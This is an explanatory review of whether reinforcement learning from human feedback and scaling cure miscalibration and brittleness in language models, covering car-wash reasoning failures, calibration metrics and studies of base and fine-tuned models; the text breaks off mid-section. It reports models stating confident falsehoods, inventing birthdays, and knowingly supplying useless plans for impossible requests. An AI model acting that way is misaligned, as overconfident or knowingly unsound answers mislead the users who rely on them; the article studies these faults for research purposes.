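# Can RLHF and Scaling Fix Miscalibration and Brittleness in Large Language Models?

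## What are miscalibration and brittleness, and why might RLHF or scale be expected to cure them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. These models answer questions on nearly any subject, but their wrong answers tend to be as fluent as their right ones. The two standard ways to improve them are to train larger models on more text and to fine-tune models on human judgments of which answers are better, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Even if these methods raise test scores, they may not make a model's confidence match its accuracy or keep its performance steady when an input is odd or slightly altered.

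In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four answered "walk", which would leave the car at home (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) lean towards that answer. They put the question in six phrasings, with the car wash 100 metres away, and compared the probability of "walk" with that of "drive". Six of the seven models favoured walking in every phrasing. Their average log-odds in favour of walking ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, or from about 9 to 1 to roughly a million to 1. The lean did not shrink steadily with model size.

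That measurement is taken straight after the prompt, before the model can write out any reasoning, so it may understate how well models do when they reason before answering. But Li and colleagues also sampled ten models with default reasoning settings, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as they stood in July 2026. On a similar question, whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to one's car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

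Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Calibration is measured over many answers, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. A calibrated model should be wrong on about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. A wrong answer given at odds of a million to 1 is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

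Anomaly detection means recognising that an input is unfamiliar, faulty or outside what the system can handle. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving liquid water with a slotted spoon. The requests were padded with numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the impossibility and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. Wu and colleagues picked the items because they expose failures, so the results don't estimate how often models fail this way in everyday use. Their labels distinguish answers that never mention the problem from those that mention it and then supply the useless plan anyway. When GLM-5.1's answers showed that it had recognised the fault, it still went along with the request 86.2% of the time.

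Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change of input that should matter little. For example, distance should not affect whether a model recommends walking or driving to a car wash, since the car has to be there. When Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, the preference for walking fell along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to drive. The need for the car only shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models therefore wrongly chose walking at short distances, switching to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly, though apparently because its preference for walking is always weak, even for coffee 10 metres away.

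All three faults are older than the chat assistants. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, treated each as a safety problem, using examples largely from image recognition, self-driving cars and automated trading. Under "Robustness", they called current systems "often brittle in the face of real-world complexity". They put anomaly detection and calibration together under "Monitoring" because both help human operators oversee a system. Anomaly detectors warn operators of unusual inputs, and calibrated confidence helps them decide when to override the system. They wrote that models "are often overconfident", and thought the greater challenge was calibration on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The faults overlap here, because a model that stayed calibrated on such inputs would at least report low confidence on the ones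 that break it.

### How developers train a model

Each stage of training optimises something different, and most of the argument about calibration is about which stage does what. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe all the stages in *Olmo 3*.

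Olmo 3's training begins with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Olmo 3 then goes through two shorter stages with the same kind of task: midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and an extension to long documents. The result is called the base model, though it already has some of the habits of a chat assistant because the midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked-out reasoning.

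Next, instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model with the same next-token loss on example requests paired with answers, so the model learns to imitate the way a helpful answer looks.

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on examples to imitate. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but skips the reward model and fine-tunes the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Olmo 3 uses DPO.

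The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a fixed rule that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. In its plain form, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

This order is conventional, but developers vary it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open pipelines, including Apertus 1.5, which puts reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage, and a version of Olmo 3 called RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. Open pipelines are useful because outsiders can test a saved copy of the model from each stage and measure how that stage improved or damaged calibration. They cannot do this when a company publishes only the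 finished model.

"Scale" here means parameters, training data and training compute. It doesn't include compute used while answering, for instance on long written reasoning. Scale applies mostly to the first stages of training. The Olmo team spent roughly 56 days on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 47 of them building the base model and about 9 on everything afterwards.

### Reading a model's confidence

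Nobody can check whether confidence matches accuracy without deciding what counts as the confidence, and a language model offers several candidates.

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*, it is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that the product of a model's token probabilities is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. It still needs interpretation. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long. To compensate, researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, which gives 0.95 again. The product also measures the probability of only one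 wording. A model that spreads its probability over "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" may give the fact a high total probability but each sentence a low one.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%" or "fairly certain". It can be obtained even when the model's probabilities are unavailable, and it is closer than those probabilities to what users and other software act on. But stated confidence is itself generated text, so it may not match the underlying probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that it also mixes whether the model internally represents its uncertainty with whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. Hedging and refusing are looser signals of the same sort, which readers interpret without having asked for them.

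To measure sampled-answer confidence, one asks a model the same question many times, groups the replies by meaning rather than wording, and takes the share in the largest group.

A second wrong answer shows how far these readings can diverge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. No single reply expressed doubt, but the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing. With the car-wash question, at odds of a million to 1, practically every sample would be "walk", so the samples would agree on a wrong answer. Repeated sampling therefore catches guesses but misses errors that the model makes consistently. A statement that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies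 which reading is meant.

### Scoring confidence

Once each answer has a confidence and a mark of right or wrong, the commonest summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

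Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at 0.9 confidence and 40 at 0.6. It gets 45 of the first 60 right, an accuracy of 0.75, and 24 of the other 40, an accuracy of 0.6. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the upper bin and 0 in the lower bin, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 32 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, that bin would be underconfident by 0.2 and the ECE would be 0.17. If all 100 answers were then put into one bin, the two bins' errors would nearly cancel. Average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.77, so the ECE would be 0.01.

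The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

In the original example, the 45 right answers at 0.9 confidence contribute 0.01 each and the 15 wrong ones 0.81 each. The 24 right answers at 0.6 confidence contribute 0.16 each and the 16 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 22.2, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.222, where lower is better.

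Honesty pays under this score. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at *q* = *p*. With a true chance of 0.7, the honest report costs 0.21 on average, a report of 0.9 costs 0.25, and a claim of certainty costs 0.30. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Plain accuracy lacks it, because a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else takes no notice of the stated probability.

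The same algebra splits the Brier score into the two terms given in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the refinement term is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) at each level of confidence. In the example, the calibration term is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135 and the refinement term is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.2085, which add up to a Brier score of 0.222.

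If the model instead attached "69%" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, since 69 of the 100 answers are right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. It would lack discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

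| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.09 | 0.0135 | 0.2085 | 0.2220 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 for those 60, 0.6 for the 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.2139 | 0.50 |

The middle row shows the original model with its "0.9" relabelled as "0.75", which repairs the calibration and leaves the discrimination unchanged. The uninformative model in the last row has a better Brier score than the overconfident one in the first. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but it doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two imperfect forecasters scores better.

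Whether scale seems to help can depend on which score is used. Across chat models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term alone. The two differ because the Brier score also includes the refinement term, which shrinks as a model gets more answers right, regardless of how well its confidence matches its accuracy. So if Brier scores improve with model size, the improvement may mostly reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration.

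Developers rarely report either figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They name one earlier exception, the GPT-4 report, in which OpenAI said the model lost calibration during post-training.

### The case for expecting a cure

The optimistic case for scale starts with the pretraining loss. −log *p* is also a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. Pretraining therefore pushes directly towards calibrated token probabilities, and a larger model trained on more text can get closer to that optimum. More text also probably leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar and includes more examples of people spotting a trick question or admitting that they don't know.

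Some evidence supports the expectation that scale will help. Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined rise with general capability, and they advise safety researchers not to work on problems that bigger models will solve anyway. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the rate of avoiding the trap ranged from 8.8% for the weakest model to 54.8% for the best, and was closely correlated with general reasoning ability.

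Preference fine-tuning might cure miscalibration and brittleness because it trains the model on raters' choices. A rater who compares a confident falsehood with "I'm not sure, but I think it was in the autumn" can choose the second. If enough raters do so, the reward model will score honest doubt highly and the language model will learn to express it. Raters can also write faulty questions on purpose and favour answers that point out the fault. This requires raters who can tell that the confident answer is false, which is easy for a common myth and hard for an obscure date. Kalai and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about why falsehoods survive fine-tuning, acknowledge that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

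A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. For example, a base model with no information about a person's birthday is calibrated if it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, but a date drawn from that distribution will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. To avoid giving a false date, the model has to express doubt or abstain when its probability for every date is low, and the next-token loss doesn't require this.

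People who discuss these hopes often conflate two claims. The first is that scale and RLHF help, so the faults shrink as models grow or as developers fine-tune them on preferences. The second is that scale and RLHF suffice, so ordinary development will remove the faults without any method aimed at them. The spread from 8.8% to 54.8% supports the claim that better models do better, but the best model on the list still failed on nearly half the items, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar point about driving in 2021, writing that massive datasets were "not enough to ensure robustness" because cars trained on petabytes of road data still failed in rare situations.

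Even the weaker claim takes care to test. A new model usually differs from the last in size, data, fine-tuning and how much it reasons before answering, so a better score can't be credited to any one of these changes. Comparing models within one family, where size varies and the training recipe stays nearly fixed, gives better evidence about scale. Comparing copies of a model saved before and after each training stage gives better evidence about fine-tuning. For either to be sufficient, the remaining error would also have to be small enough for people to act on the model's answers, and stay small on inputs unlike the training data, where a warning that the model may be wrong is most useful.

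## Are base models calibrated, and does scale make them more so?

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), an early study of question answering by models such as T5, found that the probability a model gave an answer was a poor guide to whether it was right. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each candidate answer in several ways and added retrieved text as evidence, so part of the error came from how they posed the question.

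Two years later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported much better results for four Anthropic base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers with letters and took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that answer. Each answer is then a single token, so the model can't split its probability between several wordings of the same answer. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in almost all cases as the models grew. It fell further when the prompt included five solved examples.

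This result depended heavily on the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and 20 solved examples didn't help. With ordinary options, a model only has to compare the answers with each other, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is right. The models were also no better calibrated on the BIG-Bench tasks they did well on than on the rest.

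For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. Without examples, the probability it assigned to "true" was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated. The answers that a model rated as probably true were more accurate than its answers overall, by a margin that grew with model size.

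They also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, these predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often badly calibrated on other tasks. On arithmetic, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.93, so they separated the sums it would get right from the others very well, but their Brier score was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would get. After the researchers added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, the Brier score dropped to 0.042 while the AUROC rose only to 0.99. This suggests that the original predictions had mostly ranked the sums correctly but given them the wrong probabilities. Larger models discriminated better on unfamiliar tasks, which is a separate benefit of scale from better calibration.

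Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the effect of size more cleanly by using Pythia, a family of eight base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On MMLU, none of the models scored much above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet the ECE fell steadily with size, because the larger models' confidence was in a lower and narrower range.

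Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of what they couldn't do. Another explanation fits equally well, which is that the larger models were guessing but had lost an arbitrary preference for one letter. A model that guesses among four letters has almost no calibration error if it gives each about 25%, but its confidence is useless for picking out the right answers.

The Pythia models were trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. On that task, every size had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. Size mattered more when the next token began the name of a person, place or other entity. A model can also be calibrated long before it is accurate. When Zhu and colleagues followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training, its ECE on next-token prediction dropped early and then stayed low while its accuracy kept rising.

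### How next-token training could calibrate whole answers

A multiple-choice answer is one token, so calibrated token probabilities are enough to calibrate it. Open questions are harder because a model can word the same answer in many ways, and pretraining never scores the model on the combined probability of those wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining should still calibrate base models at the level of meaning, and they explain when they expect it to fail.

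They measure sampled-answer confidence by drawing 50 answers to each question from the model's unaltered distribution and grouping them by meaning. For mathematics questions, grouping only requires extracting the final result. For other questions, a second language model reduces each reply to a short answer and groups equivalent ones, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The tested model scores a point if the largest group's answer is correct.

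Suppose that a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. One could improve it without teaching it any new facts by multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7, and of every other answer by 4/3, whenever its confidence is 70%. The largest group would then have 60% of the probability and the rest would have 40%. On the 60% of questions where the largest group is right, the loss −log *p* would rise by 0.154, and on the other 40% it would fall by 0.288, so the average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. Pretraining minimises this loss, so a well-trained model shouldn't be miscalibrated in this way.

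The general argument uses a whole family of such adjustments. Let *G* be the largest group for question *x*, and *c* the model's confidence in it. An adjustment changes the probability of each possible answer text *z* from *p* to

$$q(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in G]}}{1 - c + c\,e^{\tau(c)}},$$

where **1**[*z* ∈ *G*] is 1 if the answer belongs to the largest group and 0 otherwise. The function *τ* sets how far to raise or lower the largest group at each level of confidence, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If *a* is the accuracy at confidence *c*, the expected loss at that confidence changes at the rate *c* − *a* as *τ* moves away from zero. In the example the rate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a negative *τ* lowers the loss. The rate is zero only when confidence equals accuracy, and because the loss is convex in *τ*, no other value of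 *τ* can then do better. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any way of grouping answers, along with an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.

The theorem doesn't establish that real models have reached this point. To argue that they have, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which they can only partly justify. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) ran a related check on single-token predictions in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. For 45 saved models from four open families, they fitted corrections that used a model's predicted probabilities but not the text. On held-out text, the corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%.

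That is encouraging, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the error, because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a better correction might lower the loss more. The loss is also not very sensitive to miscalibration, because the amount a small gap adds to it grows roughly with the square of the gap. In the example above, a ten-point gap added only 0.023, and a five-point gap would add about a quarter of that.

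### Why the model has to foresee its own answer

The adjustment acts on whole answers, but a language model can only change its probabilities one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change the probability of opening with "It", and the right change depends on how often its answers beginning with "It" go on to name Paris rather than Rome. The model therefore needs to estimate, before the first token and after each one, the probability that its finished answer will fall in the largest group. This estimate doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small calculation on top of the model's ordinary token probabilities can make the adjustment. They don't prove that the model will learn this calculation in training.

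A model can plausibly make such an estimate for "What is the capital of France?", but usually not for a mathematics problem that it solves by chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. It can't predict its result before working through those steps, so it can't determine at the outset whether to make that result more or less likely. Chain of thought raises accuracy by letting the model compute something it couldn't produce at once, which is also why the argument for calibration no longer applies.

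Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition directly on five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on to each model to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers to school mathematics problems when it answered in one word, in full sentences or with chain of thought. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. It predicted poorly for chain of thought and for the smallest model's full sentences, and calibration was poor there too. This is good support for the mechanism, but it comes from only 15 combinations of model and answer format, all from one model family and one dataset.

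### What happened across model sizes

In their much broader main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including base and fine-tuned versions. They used two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions, one of them chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. Every prompt contained five examples of the desired answer style.

Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. The fine-tuned versions were often overconfident. Developers seldom publish how much data and compute they used, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error for base models answering directly.

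A small base model that answers few questions correctly can thus be about as well calibrated as a large one that answers many correctly. On the questions it can't answer, its samples differ and its measured confidence is low. Someone who reads only one reply won't see this variation, as with the wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3. The calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found is a property of the model's distribution of answers, so using it takes many samples per question.

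With chain of thought, the same base models became poorly calibrated on both mathematics datasets and, unusually, were underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right but often had only a weak lead over the others. If 60% of the samples give that answer and it is right nearly every time, confidence is about 40 points below accuracy. This is fairly harmless for someone who takes the majority answer, though it would lead them to check many answers unnecessarily. Where models were underconfident, calibration error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%, and Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that even this pattern is robust.

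### Long passages of text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied passages of up to 1,024 tokens. These give a base model more opportunity to go wrong than short answers do, because its early choices become part of the input for later ones. They compared the model's log loss, which is the average of −log *p* over human-written text, with its entropy, which is the same average over text the model generates. The two should be equal if the model is as uncertain as its performance on human text warrants.

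In base models from 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, the entropy was too high and kept rising as the passage went on, while the log loss stayed flat or fell slightly. The models became less certain as they wrote, and text with too much entropy tends to become incoherent. This can happen even if a model's probabilities are good on human text, because the model is now continuing its own text, including any mistakes in it.

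Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to see how this error changes with model size. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the exponent was around −0.05, so going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters would reduce the error by only about 22%. For programming solutions, the exponent was around −0.3, which would reduce the error by about 77% over the same range.

They explain the difference with a toy model in which generation derails whenever the model produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of a token is proportional to 1/rank^*α*, the probability of producing such a token after *m* training examples is approximately

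$$C_\alpha\, m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

Cao and colleagues estimate *α* at about 1.5 for the code, which gives an exponent of −1/3. For the two kinds of prose it is close to 1, which gives an exponent close to zero. More data adds examples of rare tokens, but it also brings in new ones that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues use the same quantity, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, to estimate how many birthdays a base model will get wrong.

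Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship between *α* and the rate of improvement. They also found that newer model families improved faster on prose than the toy model suggests, with exponents near −0.13, compared with roughly zero for older families. They suspect that better training data is responsible but can't check, because the newer families' developers haven't published the details. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

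### When higher accuracy looks like better calibration

Some of the apparent benefit of scale comes from the choice of score. On MMLU, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy across 27 base models had a 98.6% correlation with the Brier score but only a 2.5% correlation with the root-mean-square calibration error, a sharper contrast than in chat models. Other datasets and adjusted temperatures gave similar results.

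The refinement term in the Brier score explains the gap. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a root-mean-square calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so ranking them by Brier score would make the second look much better calibrated. The second model is more useful, and its lower score reflects that rather than better calibration.

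The same term can also hide progress, because it is small when nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues saw this when their models judged their own computer programs. The Brier score didn't improve with model size, because the small models' programs almost always failed and were easy to reject. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but they consider it highly misleading across models and recommend the root-mean-square error in both cases.

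Even ECE can mislead when a model's confidence barely changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested the confidence that small models state when asked. Larger models had lower ECE, but only because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, whose median stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task. If a model always states 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 50% to 80% cuts its ECE from 0.4 to 0.1, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE would rise again on a harder test. In Pythia, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed and confidence fell towards it.

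### Reconciling the results

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improves with model size, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that it doesn't. Both could be right. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the earlier improvements were for token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, whereas their own study measured agreement between sampled answers to open-ended ones. A small base model may fail to connect the letters in a multiple-choice question with the answers they stand for, which would explain why solved examples improved calibration as well as size did. Nakkiran and colleagues probably removed much of that difficulty by giving every model five examples and asking for answers in ordinary words.

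The measured effect of scale also depends on which model sizes a study covers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a family of very small models that predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, and measured how much a flexible correction could lower their loss. The correction lowered loss by 0.007 to 0.009 bits per byte at 0.8 million parameters and by less than 0.001 at 21 million. A further eightfold increase in size made little difference. A study of these models that started at 21 million parameters would therefore find almost no effect of scale, even though calibration improved with size below that point. Larger models trained on ordinary tokens may level off at a different size, but the same pattern could explain some of the disagreement about them.

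Ren and colleagues' near-zero correlation is also compatible with an improvement within one family. Their base models came from many developers and differed in data and training recipe as well as size. If data and recipe affect calibration, they could hide a modest effect of size that shows up when only size varies, as in Pythia. Even within a family, the trend may not be smooth, since Zhu and colleagues found outliers in LLaMA.

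These results change the optimistic argument for scale, in which a larger model gets closer to the minimum of a proper scoring rule and is therefore better calibrated. Larger models do reach a lower loss, but the loss reflects knowledge as well as calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language, regardless of the preceding text. Such a model is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. For short, direct answers, most of what base models gain from scale seems to be knowledge, because their calibration is already good at modest sizes. In long passages of prose, substantial calibration error remains, and scale reduces it very slowly.

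Common misconceptions are a harder case. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers questions whose correct answers follow the same pattern as the training text, and they don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular false beliefs. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, a model that predicts their text well will repeat it consistently across samples. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA in their largest models, but the correct answer was among the options in the prompt. When small models stated their confidence on the same test, it needed far more correction than on ordinary science questions at every size.

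## What does preference fine-tuning do to calibration?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence, a pair of calibration plots. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions before and after post-training (all fine-tuning after pretraining, including RLHF). It recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer option, grouped these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

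The ECE of 0.074 is low because it counts all four options. Suppose a model answers 86% of questions correctly, as the GPT-4 base model did on the whole of MMLU, and always puts all its probability on one letter. The letters it chooses make up a quarter of the probabilities, and it is overconfident about them by 14 points. It gives the other three-quarters a probability of zero, although about 4.7% of them are right. The ECE is then 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.047 = 0.07. So unless accuracy on the subset was very different, the post-trained GPT-4 had about as much calibration error as a model that was certain of every answer.

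Lost accuracy probably doesn't explain why GPT-4's calibration worsened. OpenAI found that the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. RLHF also greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, a test of popular false beliefs. Post-training therefore made GPT-4 better at rejecting common misconceptions but worse at assigning probabilities to its answers.

The plots cover one model, one set of multiple-choice questions and one way of measuring confidence. They show the model only before and after post-training as a whole, and OpenAI didn't publish its training method, so nobody outside the company can tell from them whether RLHF, instruction tuning or the chat format raised the error.

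### Six pairs of models

Earlier studies had tested fine-tuned models only in the chat format, so the format itself might have caused their miscalibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of the format from the effect of the training. They took a smaller and a larger model from each of three open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and compared the base version of each with the developer's final fine-tuned version. They ran the fine-tuned version on MMLU twice, first with the same plain prompt as the base model and then inside its chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's.

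It was a minor contributor. Fine-tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average and the chat template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose at both steps, by 3.7 and 1.1 points. Four of the six models are enough to show how much the effect varied:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, fine-tuned, plain prompt | ECE, fine-tuned, chat template | Error rate with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
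| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

The last column is for comparison. When ECE is computed only on the chosen answer, a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. Both Gemma models are almost at that ceiling, and both Llama models are a little over halfway to it. The Qwen3 models, with ECEs of 0.242 and 0.137, reach 89% and 82% of theirs.

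In every family the larger model ended up with the lower ECE, mostly because it made fewer mistakes. Within each family, the ECEs of the two sizes are a similar fraction of their ceilings, so the larger model is nearly as overconfident, relative to its error rate, as the smaller one.

These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. The paper describes calculating over all four options, as OpenAI did, but its Brier score of 0.416 for the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B is higher than that method can produce at 58% accuracy. The figures are consistent with a calculation on the chosen answer alone, which gives much larger values for the same behaviour.

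*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) repeated OpenAI's test on models from five developers, using four question sets that ranged from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. Fine-tuning raised the ECE in most model families. On almost every question, many of the fine-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, which Müller and colleagues call polarisation. Such a model's ECE depends mainly on its accuracy, as it did for the small models that always stated high confidence.

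Mistral's models were an exception, so turning a base model into an assistant evidently does not have to make it miscalibrated. Developers disclose too little about their training for anyone to say what Mistral did differently.

### When the answer is the model's own

The chat template had a small effect on letter probabilities, but it mattered more when researchers asked a model how sure it was. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models express more confidence in an answer when the transcript shows it as their own. They put the same answer into two versions of a conversation. In one, the user asked the question and the answer appeared in the model's turn. In the other, the user supplied both.

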